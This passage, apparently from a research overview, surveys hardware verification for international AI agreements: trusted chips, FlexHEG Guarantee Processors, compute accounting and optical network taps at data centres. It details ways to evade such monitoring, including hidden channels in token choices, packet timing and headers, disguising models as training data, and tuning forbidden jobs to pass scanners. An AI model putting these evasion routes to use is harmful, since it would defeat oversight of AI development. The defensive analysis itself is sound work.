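Recording a physical fingerprint of every chip at the factory and checking it again on arrival would be a cheaper way to prevent swaps. The laboratory could then use its time for a few thorough examinations. Both sides should also keep some spare chips from each batch in jointly sealed storage. If imaging improves in five years, they could examine the spares again, so a supplier that tampered with the chips would have to consider the risk of being discovered later.

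### Can the two sides build up trust?

Ilhan and colleagues judge that no single technique is sufficient, so they propose using several together and matching the effort to the importance of the chip. In an AI verification system, this could mean destructive scans for the chip that signs reports and lighter checks for the fan controller. They also want neutral authorities to do the verification, and methods for sharing manufacturing data without revealing trade secrets. They aim to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed", even between geopolitical competitors.

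Combining checks works better if they fail for different reasons. A design review won't detect a change made by the foundry, but imaging might. Imaging won't detect a copied key, but generating the key inside the chip prevents the copying. If a designer hides a backdoor in a complicated design description, however, the finished chip will match that description, so more imaging won't help and only the design review can catch the backdoor.

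A neutral authority could help with confidentiality, because a company might show it documents that it would never show a rival. But the two states would have to agree on the authority's staff, laboratory and equipment, and they would need to check its computers. The IAEA is a useful precedent for neutral inspection, but its work does not include certifying that a chip with billions of transistors contains no backdoor.

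*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which describes the proposed FlexHEG processor, predicts that trust will develop over successive designs. Each side would share its design documents and source code, and experts from the other would review every design decision. They would investigate any choice that lacked a good justification, and if they found flaws, they would fix them in the next generation. The process could begin with processors already deployed for commercial security. If the existing design was unacceptable, the two sides could draft a new one together.

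Cankaya's draft recommends that researchers "strongly" de-prioritise general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states would both trust. One reason is that the inspectors have to prove that nothing malicious is present. Another is that other parts are complex too. A network monitor needs a transceiver to turn light into bits, and the transceiver contains its own sophisticated signal processor. Cankaya says securing such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure even when only one country has to trust them.

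The strongest evidence for Cankaya's position comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades working on electronics that both sides could trust. Cankaya says they failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. An AI accelerator is vastly more complex than the instruments they were trying to build.

Proof that a shared chip contains no Trojan matters less against an opponent who wants to avoid detection. A state that plants one risks being caught by a hostile review, random scans or sealed samples that its rival can examine years later. But its engineers might pass the Trojan off as an honest mistake, and one undetected Trojan could defeat the whole monitoring system at once.

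The two camps also have different deadlines. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and an enclosure to existing chips or servers would probably take one to three years, so they want work to start well before an agreement. Sisejkovic and colleagues assumed 10 to 15 years of work when they chose their research goals for a formally verified supply chain. AI tools may shorten these times, but a process that needs several generations of chips can't meet Cankaya's deadline of weeks or months.

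### Old, simple or very small chips

The case for sharing a chip is much stronger if the chip can be simple. In arms control, an *information barrier* is an instrument that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passes. Inspectors could use one to check that a nuclear warhead is real without learning how it works. The host worries that the instrument will reveal the design, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. A host who controls everything "can design a machine that always gives you a green light", as the physicist Alexander Glaser put it in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019).

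In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser describe an information barrier they built around the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers and arcade machines. The chip has only about 4,200 transistors. Its designers could hardly have expected anyone to use it for warhead inspections decades later, so they had little reason to include a backdoor for that purpose. Its features are about 8 micrometres wide, nearly 300 times the 28 nanometres of the newest chip in the Bochum test, and large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope.

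The prototype used an Apple IIe computer, a standard radiation detector and a custom circuit board with an open design. The detector measured the energies of gamma rays from an object, and the Apple compared them with a stored measurement using a simple statistical test. It could detect subtle differences in two to three minutes, so the old processor was powerful enough for the job. No pair of rival states has adopted the system. Rivals would have to examine the custom board as carefully as the processor, and make sure that nobody had put a modern chip inside an old package.

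The 6502 in an Apple IIe runs at about one million cycles per second, which is usually much too slow for monitoring AI. Even if it could hash one byte per cycle, which it can't, keeping up with a single 100-gigabit network link would take about 12,500 of them. A processor this slow might be able to hash the readings of a power meter that reports once a second, or check that a sealed facility sends out only "pass" or "fail". Both jobs are useful, but the facility would still need fast computers to determine which result to send.

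A new chip made with an old process may be a better compromise. Scher and Thiergart note that a separate governance processor needs much less performance than the AI chip. A circuit that only computes hashes can be small, and several copies can work in parallel. At 130 nanometres, the two sides could publish the whole layout using an open process kit. In the Bochum test, imaging found every change on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips, so inspecting a sample of such small, old-process chips should be practical. They would cost more and use more power, which is acceptable for a monitor but not for an accelerator.

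Some instruments can work without digital chips. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes the first complete warhead-measurement system with no digital logic, firmware or programmable part in the signal path. Its circuits select neutron signals by arrival time and strength, and count them. An AI monitor needs some digital parts because hashing is a digital operation, but its designers can reduce the number that both sides have to examine.

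Given today's inspection methods, Cankaya's advice seems right for AI accelerators, because neither side could check the whole chip. The argument for giving up is much weaker for a small hashing chip with a published layout. Rivals could try the FlexHEG approach on such a chip first, by designing it together and then paying independent teams to hide changes in some copies. The share of changes that inspectors found would give both sides a measured detection rate to discuss.

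## How would a monitor built into the accelerator work?

Even a small chip that both rivals trusted would need a way to observe the accelerator. The most detailed plan for this is FlexHEG, which Davidad (David Dalrymple) proposed and then developed with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann. It puts a *Guarantee Processor* beside the accelerator, inside a protective enclosure. The Guarantee Processor monitors the accelerator's work, checks it against agreed rules and signs the result. If the parties choose, it can also block work that breaks the rules.

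### From automatic rules to signed claims

Davidad originally wanted chips that would enforce a shared set of rules by themselves, without reporting to anyone. The first memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggested that this would make chip registries, location checks and even human inspections unnecessary. It predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

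*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (August 2024), describes a design in which the accelerator would permanently disable itself if someone tampered with it. At the time, engineers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

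In April 2025 the team published a three-part series for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, concludes that the original vision is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. One reason is that a chip can't detect its owner's intentions. If a model is searching a computer system for weaknesses, for example, the chip can't detect whether the owner plans to repair them or exploit them. Early devices would also need occasional inspections, which require a registry of where the devices are. The series therefore treats automatic enforcement as optional, and a FlexHEG device could simply help its owner prove claims to others.

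The second part, by Petrie and Aarne, mentions an existing prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. The prototype is much simpler than a monitor that can follow a training run across thousands of accelerators. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) still described FlexHEG as a proposal, and as one layer of AI governance that would need others.

### Where to put the monitor

The quickest option is to change the firmware on processors that accelerators already contain. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly have 10 to 40 small control processors each, and at least one can access everything in the GPU. But the manufacturer would have to sign the new firmware, and rivals would have trouble auditing it on a proprietary chip. Physical attacks can also defeat secure boot on some devices, which would let the prover run firmware without the monitor.

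Petrie and Aarne prefer a design they call an *interlock*, in which all data and instructions must pass through the monitor to enter or leave the accelerator. The verifier then needs to know much less about the accelerator's internal design, and the prover can't bypass the monitor without breaking into the enclosure. But a slow monitor would also slow the accelerator.

An interlock could be a circuit inside a future accelerator or a modified *network interface controller*, the component that connects a server to the data-centre network. Current controllers can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second, and many contain programmable processors. They are also replaceable; Amazon, for example, fits its own controllers in its Nvidia NVL72 systems.

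| | New firmware | Modified network controller | Interlock inside the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | The chip's internal state | Network traffic, plus memory that it reads directly | Everything that enters or leaves the chip, and possibly its internal state |
| Existing chips | Yes, if the manufacturer cooperates | Yes, if the part is replaceable | No |
| Main weakness | Hard to audit | Misses traffic on other links | Needs a new chip design |

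The last weakness of the network controller matters because accelerators in an NVL72 rack exchange data over separate, faster links called NVLink. The controller could read the accelerators' memory to find out what was exchanged, but a sophisticated prover might be able to falsify those readings. The designers could also put the whole rack in one enclosure and monitor only the data that cross its boundary, but they would then know less about how the accelerators inside had divided the work.

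The computing power needed to encrypt data leaving the enclosure depends on where the monitor sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic between an H100 and the broader network would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the H100's. Encrypting its NVLink traffic would take about 3%, and encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory would take about 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce this overhead.

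### Following a job through the interlock

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on three accelerators, A, B and C, and prove that the training stayed below an agreed limit. The Guarantee Processors first set up an encrypted cluster:

1. The developer declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each Guarantee Processor gets the public keys of the accelerators on its list. It can look them up in a stored table, or request them from an outside authority that must approve the connection.
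3. Each Guarantee Processor generates a random session key for the data it will send. It encrypts this key so that only the approved recipients can read it, and sends it to them.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key and load it into their encryption hardware. They can also check that the sender has approval.

From then on, an accelerator outside the cluster can't read the data. If the parties use an outside authority in the second step, that authority also learns the size and layout of every cluster before work begins.

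Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, since AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. This saves effort but makes a break-in more damaging, because someone who compromised one accelerator could read or forge messages from every accelerator that sends data to it. Occasional signatures with the sender's private key would make forgery harder but would not stop the intruder from reading the data.

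During training, the Guarantee Processors attach a *receipt* to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. They can also record hashes of the training data. At the end, a Guarantee Processor combines the receipts. If accelerators A, B and C contributed 3, 4 and 2 units of computation, it could sign the claim "the model with this hash took less than 10 units to train". The verifier checks the signature without learning the exact total, the model's design or how the accelerators shared the work.

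Receipts can also support the claim that no forbidden training took place. The prover collects receipts for everything its accelerators did in a month, including idle time, and shows that these account for the data centre's full capacity. This method, called *compute accounting*, needs the same inventory of chips as attestation does.

### Counting operations across many accelerators

The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to its capabilities, and some regulations set thresholds based on it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. A developer could evade a limit by presenting one large training run as several small, unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose counting every operation that could have contributed to a result, wherever it took place.

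Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each accelerator kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting its first 2,000 operations twice.

To avoid this, each interlock keeps a separate entry for every accelerator and sends its whole log with the data.

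| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

When a log arrives, the interlock compares it with its own and keeps the higher number for each accelerator:

*n*ᵢ ← max(*n*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ),

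where *n*ᵢ is its own entry for accelerator *i* and *m*ᵢ is the entry it has just received. The total is the sum of the entries, here 3,000. All the accelerators restart before the job, so that no uncounted results remain in their memory. Even with a million accelerators, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes, which is small beside the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange.

The total errs towards overcounting in one respect, since B's 1,000 operations would count even if B had spent them on something unrelated during the same session. But the method can also miss work. If ten accelerators try to solve a problem and only the successful one sends its answer onwards, the log leaves out the work of the other nine.

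Data from outside the cluster are a larger gap. A developer could train a model up to the limit, save it, and bring it back disguised as training data for a new run. To prevent this, the interlock could hash all incoming data and require an auditor's signature confirming that the data with that hash are genuine. Alternatively, it could accept only data with a hash registered three months earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with this delay and a limit of 10^26 operations, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting.

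The count is also a poor measure of capability, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. A developer could also train several specialised models separately, each below the limit, and combine them into a larger system that passes each question to the right model. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, such a system would probably be less capable than a single model trained with the same total number of operations. The paper suggests setting limits conservatively and looking for many similar training runs happening at the same time.

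### Four ways to check other rules

Some rules, such as a ban on a particular training method, can't be checked with a count alone. Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to check them, and the simplest is **logging**. The device takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and stores their hashes. In an audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how each led to the next. Auditors can investigate almost anything this way, but they also see the developer's secrets. The developer could keep the logs private unless there was an incident, as with an aircraft's black box.

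**Local scanning** keeps the details inside the device. Software checks power use, memory use and the pattern of messages between accelerators for signs of forbidden work. A language model running on the same hardware could help examine the logs. The developer doesn't have to change anything, but the scanner can miss forbidden work or flag permitted work. A prover who knows how the scanner works could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. One defence is to scan old logs again whenever the software improves, so that a prover who escapes detection today still risks exposure later.

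The third approach is a **declared compute graph**, a list of every mathematical operation in the job and every transfer of data between operations. The developer can declare the whole graph in advance if the calculation is fixed. In many modern models, however, the input determines which parts of the model are used, so the developer has to declare the operations as they happen.

The Guarantee Processor then checks that the accelerator did what the developer declared. If the developer declared that the accelerator multiplied two large matrices, the Guarantee Processor can recompute a few random entries of the answer and compare them with the accelerator's results. Petrie and Aarne would like the Guarantee Processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the work. These checks are convincing only if the Guarantee Processor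 reads the real contents of the accelerator's memory.

If each accelerator produced 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, a cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte per second, so the devices would have to summarise the graph as they went along. Petrie and Aarne still consider a built-in monitor the best target for ambitious research, because it could be more private than an audit and harder to fool than a scanner.

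Finally, the hardware could accept work only through an **approved framework**, a set of programming tools that makes forbidden jobs impossible or easy to recognise. For example, it could require developers to enter a model's size before training it. This avoids much of the guesswork but restricts how researchers can work. Adapting a popular framework such as PyTorch would be quicker than writing a new one, but its programmers did not design it to withstand hostile users.

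### Who can change the rules?

Each Guarantee Processor stores the public keys of the parties that may approve new firmware, including new rules. When an update arrives, the processor hashes it, checks the signatures and installs it only if at least *k* of the *n* parties have validly signed. Small changes could need fewer signatures than replacing all the software.

The choice of *k* determines who can impose a change and who can block one. If a change needs six of nine votes, any six can impose a rule on the other three, perhaps one that slows a rival's chips. A state would need four votes to be sure of blocking it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist on a veto, and suggest requiring signatures from every member of a small group of major states or blocs. But the party least worried about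 a risk could then block any rule meant to reduce it.

An owner might also refuse to install a stricter rule. If the device only produces evidence, this is a small problem, because its signed claims show which version of the rules it checked. If the device enforces the rules, each version could expire after about three months, and the device would lock until the owner installed the next one.

Expiry dates would let one party threaten to lock everybody's chips by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of parties extend the current version. If one signature is enough, however, a state could agree to a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with three parties, any two could then refuse an extension to put pressure on the third. Devices could also prove which version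 they are running, although a state might claim that some of its chips had gone missing.

These arrangements need testing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports no prototype of a related scheme in which several parties approve a training run. Its open questions include how to handle a party that doesn't respond.

### Coercion and sabotage

The most serious objection to FlexHEG is that a device that can enforce rules also gives somebody power over the chips. An owner can block a stop signal, so a reliable remote off-switch has to work by withholding permission for the chips to keep running. Anyone who controls the permissions could use them to force concessions on issues unrelated to AI.

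One reply is to share control among several states. Another is a *baseline ruleset*, a permanent set of allowed uses that remains available when other permissions expire. It could allow any computation on a small cluster, for example. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline, because owners could refuse the update. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, early devices probably could not reliably rule out abusive updates in advance.

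The strongest reply is to use FlexHEG only for verification, with no expiring permissions or compulsory updates. The owner could then refuse a request for evidence and keep using the chips, although its rivals might suspect a violation. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably also make an agreement more stable. If a state secretly found a way around enforced rules, it could gain a lead while its rivals' chips were still locked. Under a verification-only agreement, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the violation.

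They illustrate this with a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Breaking the agreement first does not pay if

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *d* < 1,

where *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *d* is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *d* is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, *d* must be below about 56%, so a small head start could be enough to tempt a state. Nobody can measure these values well, but the model does show why fast detection matters.

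Verification-only devices could still be used for sabotage. An interlock carries all the accelerator's data, so a backdoor hidden in it could stop the accelerator on command or introduce small errors that slowly ruin a training run. Petrie and Aarne compare the second danger to Stuxnet, the malware that secretly damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

As a safeguard, each device could have two Guarantee Processors, one from each bloc, with a result accepted only if they agree. Neither bloc could then forge a claim alone, but either could stop the accelerator by making its processor disagree. Three processors could settle disagreements by majority vote, but the rivals would have to agree on who makes the third. A monitor that can observe the data but not interrupt it would be safer for the prover, although its evidence would be easier to falsify.

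### Old chips and a tempting target

Another objection is that a complete FlexHEG device needs new chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. New firmware, replacement network controllers and tamper-evident enclosures could cover some of them. Older chips also become less important as companies install faster ones. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a chip generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. But a state that wanted to break an agreement could use its old chips for longer, so the verifier would still need another way to monitor them.

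The Guarantee Processor would also be an obvious target for attackers. It can read valuable data and sign claims that rivals rely on, so an intruder might steal model weights or forge evidence. Petrie and colleagues would make it as simple as possible and publish its design. It could work without an internet connection, since it needs only occasional updates and sends out only short signed claims. They add that its encryption and enclosure would protect the accelerator against some attacks that are possible today.

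Baker and colleagues think that using the same chips to run AI and to verify it creates an especially severe security problem. Improving the security features could delay or change the whole accelerator, which its manufacturer has commercial reasons to resist. They suggest putting the verification hardware outside the AI chip, so that engineers can design each for its own purpose. A FlexHEG network controller partly achieves this separation, but it still has to handle the prover's unencrypted data, and both sides have to trust the processor inside it.

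## Can monitoring work without a processor that both sides trust?

A processor that both rivals trust may take years to develop, so Cankaya and four co-authors looked for a design that doesn't need one. Their Secure Gateway Device monitors the wires that enter and leave a data centre instead of the chips inside it. Each side supplies some of the device's processors and distrusts the other's. Simple optical parts give each side a copy of what the other's processors send, so that each side can repeat the calculation on its own equipment and compare the results. Cankaya calls this mutual checking "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

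The design began as an entry in a research challenge on AI governance, and the team presented a fuller version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. So far it exists on paper and in a software simulation.

### Splitters, diodes and re-emission

An *optical splitter* copies the signal in a glass fibre. The simplest kind is two fibres fused together so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. It has no transistors or software, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. If a fibre carries hashes from the data centre to the verifier, a splitter can give the prover a copy of the signal. Copper cables don't allow this, because a device has to read the electrical signal and send it again.

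A *data diode* lets data travel in only one direction. On a fibre, an *optical isolator* can do this by blocking light in the other direction. With an isolator behind the splitter, the prover can read the hashes but can't send light back into the verifier's link. For extra protection, Cankaya suggests a transmitter that can't receive and a receiver that has no laser. Splitters on both sides of the diode would reveal any light travelling the wrong way.

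A malicious transmitter could also send the correct hashes while hiding a second message in slight changes to the light's wavelength or polarisation, which an ordinary receiver ignores. *Optical-electrical-optical re-emission* removes such messages. A receiver turns the light into electrical bits, and a new laser sends the bits onwards without the hidden changes.

Unlike a splitter, a re-emitter contains complex electronics, so its owner could tamper with the data. The prover would own the re-emitter on the hash link, because the prover is the side that fears a leak. The verifier would use another splitter to check that the hashes coming out match the ones its own processor sent in.

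### The path of one answer

Suppose a customer asks a question and the model's answer has 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The server sends each token as soon as it is ready, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. Cankaya and colleagues assume one token per packet, so 120 packets travel through the internal switches towards the edge of the site, reaching the Secure Gateway Device just before the site encrypts outgoing traffic. If the prover also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device hashes the encrypted data and the prover stores the keys with its records.

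Each packet has a *payload*, which here contains the token and its formatting, and a *header*, which contains the addresses, port numbers and counters that network equipment uses to deliver it. Some header values are arbitrary. For example, a computer opening a connection can typically choose among 28,232 port numbers, enough to hide almost 15 bits of information. A verifier who later reran the model could check the token, but not whether the port number contained a message.

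An *active warden* removes these choices. It sets unused padding to zero, replaces port numbers and initial counters with random ones, and keeps a table of the changes so that the connection still works. For example, if a counter starts at 5,000 and the warden changes it to 9,000, the warden adds 4,000 to every later number in that direction and subtracts 4,000 from the acknowledgements that come back. The table needs about 200 bytes per connection.

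The gaps between packets can also carry a message. For example, a short gap could stand for 0 and a long one for 1. The warden therefore stores the packets briefly, perhaps for 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule. A model usually takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token, so customers would hardly notice the delay. Storing and resending the packets also removes any message hidden in the light itself.

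A hash processor that the verifier relies on then hashes the payloads in groups. If each group contains 150 packets, the first hash covers all 120 packets of this answer and the first 30 of the next one. The prover records which answers each hash covers so it can find them if the verifier asks. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store, but the evaluation facility has to recompute more answers to check each hash.

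Grouping also makes it harder for the verifier to guess what a hash contains. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess a sequence of up to about seven tokens of ordinary text within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

The hash processor has now read the customer's answer, so the prover needs to know that only the hash gets out. The hash passes through the prover's re-emitter, which sends it on a fixed schedule. A splitter gives the prover a copy of what the verifier receives. The prover hashes its own record of the 150 packets and compares the result with that copy. If the hash processor had added a customer's name or changed a single bit, the two would not match. Both sides note when each hash arrives instead of having the device send timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could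 hide a message.

| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Neither side has to trust it | Both check its output through splitters |
| Hash processor | Verifier | The prover recomputes the hashes |
| Re-emitter for the hashes | Prover | The verifier compares its input and output |
| Splitters and isolators | Both | Both can inspect them |

These checks cover only the fibres. A verifier's processor that reads unencrypted customer data must also have no hidden radio or other way to send the data out.

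### A random number that neither side controls

The warden needs random numbers for the headers. A fixed formula would be easy to check, but outsiders might predict the numbers and hijack connections. If one side chose the numbers, it could hide messages in them. The two sides therefore generate them together with a *coin-flip protocol*.

Suppose they need a number from 0 to 15. The prover's device picks 6, and the verifier's device picks 11.

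1. Each device hashes its number together with a long random string, and sends the hash to the other device.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and strings.
3. Each device hashes what the other revealed and checks that it matches the earlier hash.
4. Both devices write the two numbers in binary and compare them digit by digit. They write 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ, an operation called XOR.

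In binary, 6 is 0110 and 11 is 1011, so the result is 1101, or 13.

The prover can't steer the result, because it has to commit to 6 before it learns the verifier's number. At that point, the verifier's 16 possible numbers lead to 16 different results, all equally likely if the verifier chose at random. If the prover saw the verifier's 11 and tried to make the result 4, it would have to change its own number to 15, which doesn't match the hash it has already sent. The verifier can't change its number either, so the result is random as long as at least one side chooses at random. The long string keeps either device from guessing the other's number from its hash.

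A device that receives the other device's number first can still withhold its own if the result would be bad for its side. This would be obvious, and repeated withholding would be hard to explain as bad luck.

In practice, the devices would generate large batches of numbers in advance, and the warden would use them in strict order. Each side would watch the warden's output through a splitter to check that it had used the right numbers. The verifier's device would also hold the numbers, so it must not be able to send them out of the building. Otherwise, the verifier could use them to attack the prover's connections.

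### Traffic and storage at full size

Cankaya and colleagues base their estimates on a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. At 200 bytes per token, the answers total 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, which would fit on a single 400-gigabit link.

Hashing at that speed is also feasible. Twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit can process about 410 gigabits per second and take up roughly 13% of a chip that costs about $4,000. The chip is a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. This makes a hardware Trojan harder to plant, since the manufacturer doesn't know in advance what the circuits will do.

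In a year, the prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of answers, which would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. Cankaya and colleagues put the cost at about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes if the device hashed every packet separately, but only 2 petabytes if it hashed 100 at a time. Compression and more efficient formatting would also reduce the amount the prover has to store.

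The estimates assume that the site answers customers' questions with a language model, but other work could produce more data. In tests on H100 chips, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much output per GPU-hour as a language model, before compression or formatting.

### What could still leak out?

A prover might secretly train a model and try to smuggle it out of the building. The gateway is meant to make this too slow to be useful. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information could still get past the gateway at a site with 200,000 accelerators. The times in the table are for a one-terabyte model.

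| Hidden channel | Capacity | Time to send the model | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens in answers | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days | Make reruns exact |
| Number of packets sent every 10 milliseconds | 1,900 bits per second on a 100-gigabit link | 130 years | Fix the number for each connection |
| Faked hardware failures | 1,000 bits per day | About 20 million years | Look for suspicious failure rates |

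The first channel exists because reruns must tolerate small mismatches. Rounding differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely, so the prover can encode data by choosing between them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, based on earlier research. The figure of 40 megabits per second is a worst case that assumes the whole site is busy and the prover controls every answer.

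The order of packets could also carry a lot of information if the warden did not control it. Ten packets, five from each of two connections, can leave in 252 orders without changing the order within either connection. That is enough to encode almost 8 bits, and a real site has far more packets and connections. The warden would therefore have to send the connections' packets in a fixed order.

How much leakage matters depends on what the prover wants to hide. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that secretly exporting 0.1% of the answers from a site with 100,000 accelerators would take 1.6 to 3.2 megabits per second. The token channel at a site that size could carry up to 20 megabits per second. So unless reruns become nearly exact, the gateway would stop crude smuggling but leave room for a sizeable secret inference service. Cankaya guesses that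 exact reruns and strict rules for other outgoing data might still leave about 100 bits per second. That would be far too slow to export a model but enough for a password or a short answer from a secret calculation.

The gateway does even less to control what comes in. Customers' prompts can contain almost anything, so the prover could disguise secret instructions as ordinary requests. The warden could rephrase prompts to destroy hidden messages, but this might make the answers worse.

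### Frontend taps and backend taps

The gateway sits on the frontend. Taps on the backend could provide more direct evidence of secret work because they capture tensors. Taps could also go on the storage network, which carries training data and saved models.

Cankaya compared the options for a unit of 256 Nvidia accelerators that costs about $12 million.

| | Frontend | Storage network | Network between accelerators |
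|---|---|---|---|
| What the tap captures | Prompts, answers and operators' commands | Training data and saved models | Tensors |
| Data rate to plan for | Under 1 gigabit per second | About 3,000 gigabits per second | About 200,000 gigabits per second |
| Realistic coverage | Everything | Hashes of everything | Random samples |
| Hardware cost, as a share of the data centre | Under 0.01% | 0.3–0.5% | 0.2–1.5% |
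| Main blind spot | Secret work whose results stay inside | Secret use of a declared model | Work that stays within a rack or pod |

The costs don't include guarding the site. Even assuming 100 times as much traffic as Cankaya expects, the frontend figure is only $885,000 for a site with 200,000 accelerators.

Nobody could afford to store all the traffic between accelerators, so Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every fibre that leaves the unit and using an optical switch to connect one splitter at a time to a recorder. The prover wouldn't know which fibre would be recorded, so any tensor could end up in the sample. The evaluation facility could then rerun part of the declared work and check whether it produces the recorded tensor. Splitters suit this job because they don't delay the traffic, whereas an active warden would slow the accelerators down.

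Hashes may not be enough to protect the prover's secrets, though. The prover probably can't keep every tensor, and recreating one precisely enough to match its hash may be difficult. The tap might therefore have to store the sampled tensors themselves, which would make it a much more attractive target for theft.

Optical splitters also can't copy data sent over copper cables, which connect the accelerators in an Nvidia NVL72 rack. A modified switch or signal repeater could copy it, but only with the manufacturer's help and after at least a year of development. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so a large training run could finish inside one pod without sending data through a tap between pods. As manufacturers connect more chips inside each rack, Cankaya expects frontend and storage taps to become more important.

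A backend tap also has to work with very little light. A typical 400-gigabit transmitter sends about 1 to 2 milliwatts on each channel, so a splitter that diverts 10% of the signal gives the monitor 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. A good laboratory receiver needs about 0.11 milliwatts at the signalling rate of these links, so some monitors would barely work. At twice that rate, the best published receiver Cankaya found needs 0.33 milliwatts, so the monitor would need an amplifier. Slides from Cisco (2025) cite a forecast that most ports in AI backend networks will run at 1,600 gigabits per second in 2027, a speed that uses the doubled signalling rate.

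The splitter also weakens the signal on the main link, because it diverts some of the light. Cankaya uses data from Meta's data centres to conclude that even a 10% loss of light would measurably increase the number of failed links. The frontend gateway largely avoids this problem because it has few links, and engineers can design them for splitting from the start.

Amodo has studied these practical issues in *Network Tapping for AI Verification: A Technical Assessment*. According to Cankaya, the assessment compares tap technologies and focuses on three concerns about integrating them: the light available on each link, reliability and delay. Amodo's engineers also gave Cankaya feedback on the feasibility study. The firm has a commercial interest in verification, as its head acknowledges in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (tomsmilton).

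Another option is to limit the backend's speed instead of recording its traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference (running a finished model), and Amodo has built a prototype limiter. A speed limit could make large-scale training impractical, but it would not identify which model is answering customers.

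### What nobody has shown yet

Most parts of the gateway already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers have built an active warden that handles 100 gigabits per second. But the designers of existing wardens assumed that one party would trust the device. The version for two rivals has run only as a Python simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. Real traffic from 100,000 accelerators would arrive about 8,000 times as fast.

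It is also unclear how simple the warden can be. Cankaya's draft calls for fixed circuits without software. But the warden has to track thousands of connections, and Cankaya and colleagues expect large sites to do this with software running on many machines. Splitters would still let both sides check the output, but software would give attackers more ways to disrupt the device. Cankaya considers a warden built from fixed FPGA circuits one of the most "shovel-ready" engineering problems in the field.

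The verifier also has to know that every fibre leaving the site passes through the gateway, and that nobody changes the wiring later. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo's public assessment of the field's progress rates both the assurance of tap installation and physical security as "not on track". The device's power cable can also carry hidden signals, and Cankaya lists mass-producible power filters among the unsolved problems.

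If the verifier's end of the link is abroad, the prover might be able to drop some of the hashes before they arrive. Cankaya suggests that the tap could regularly sign a summary of all its earlier hashes, so that the verifier would notice if any were missing, or that a representative of the verifier could be based in or near the data centre.

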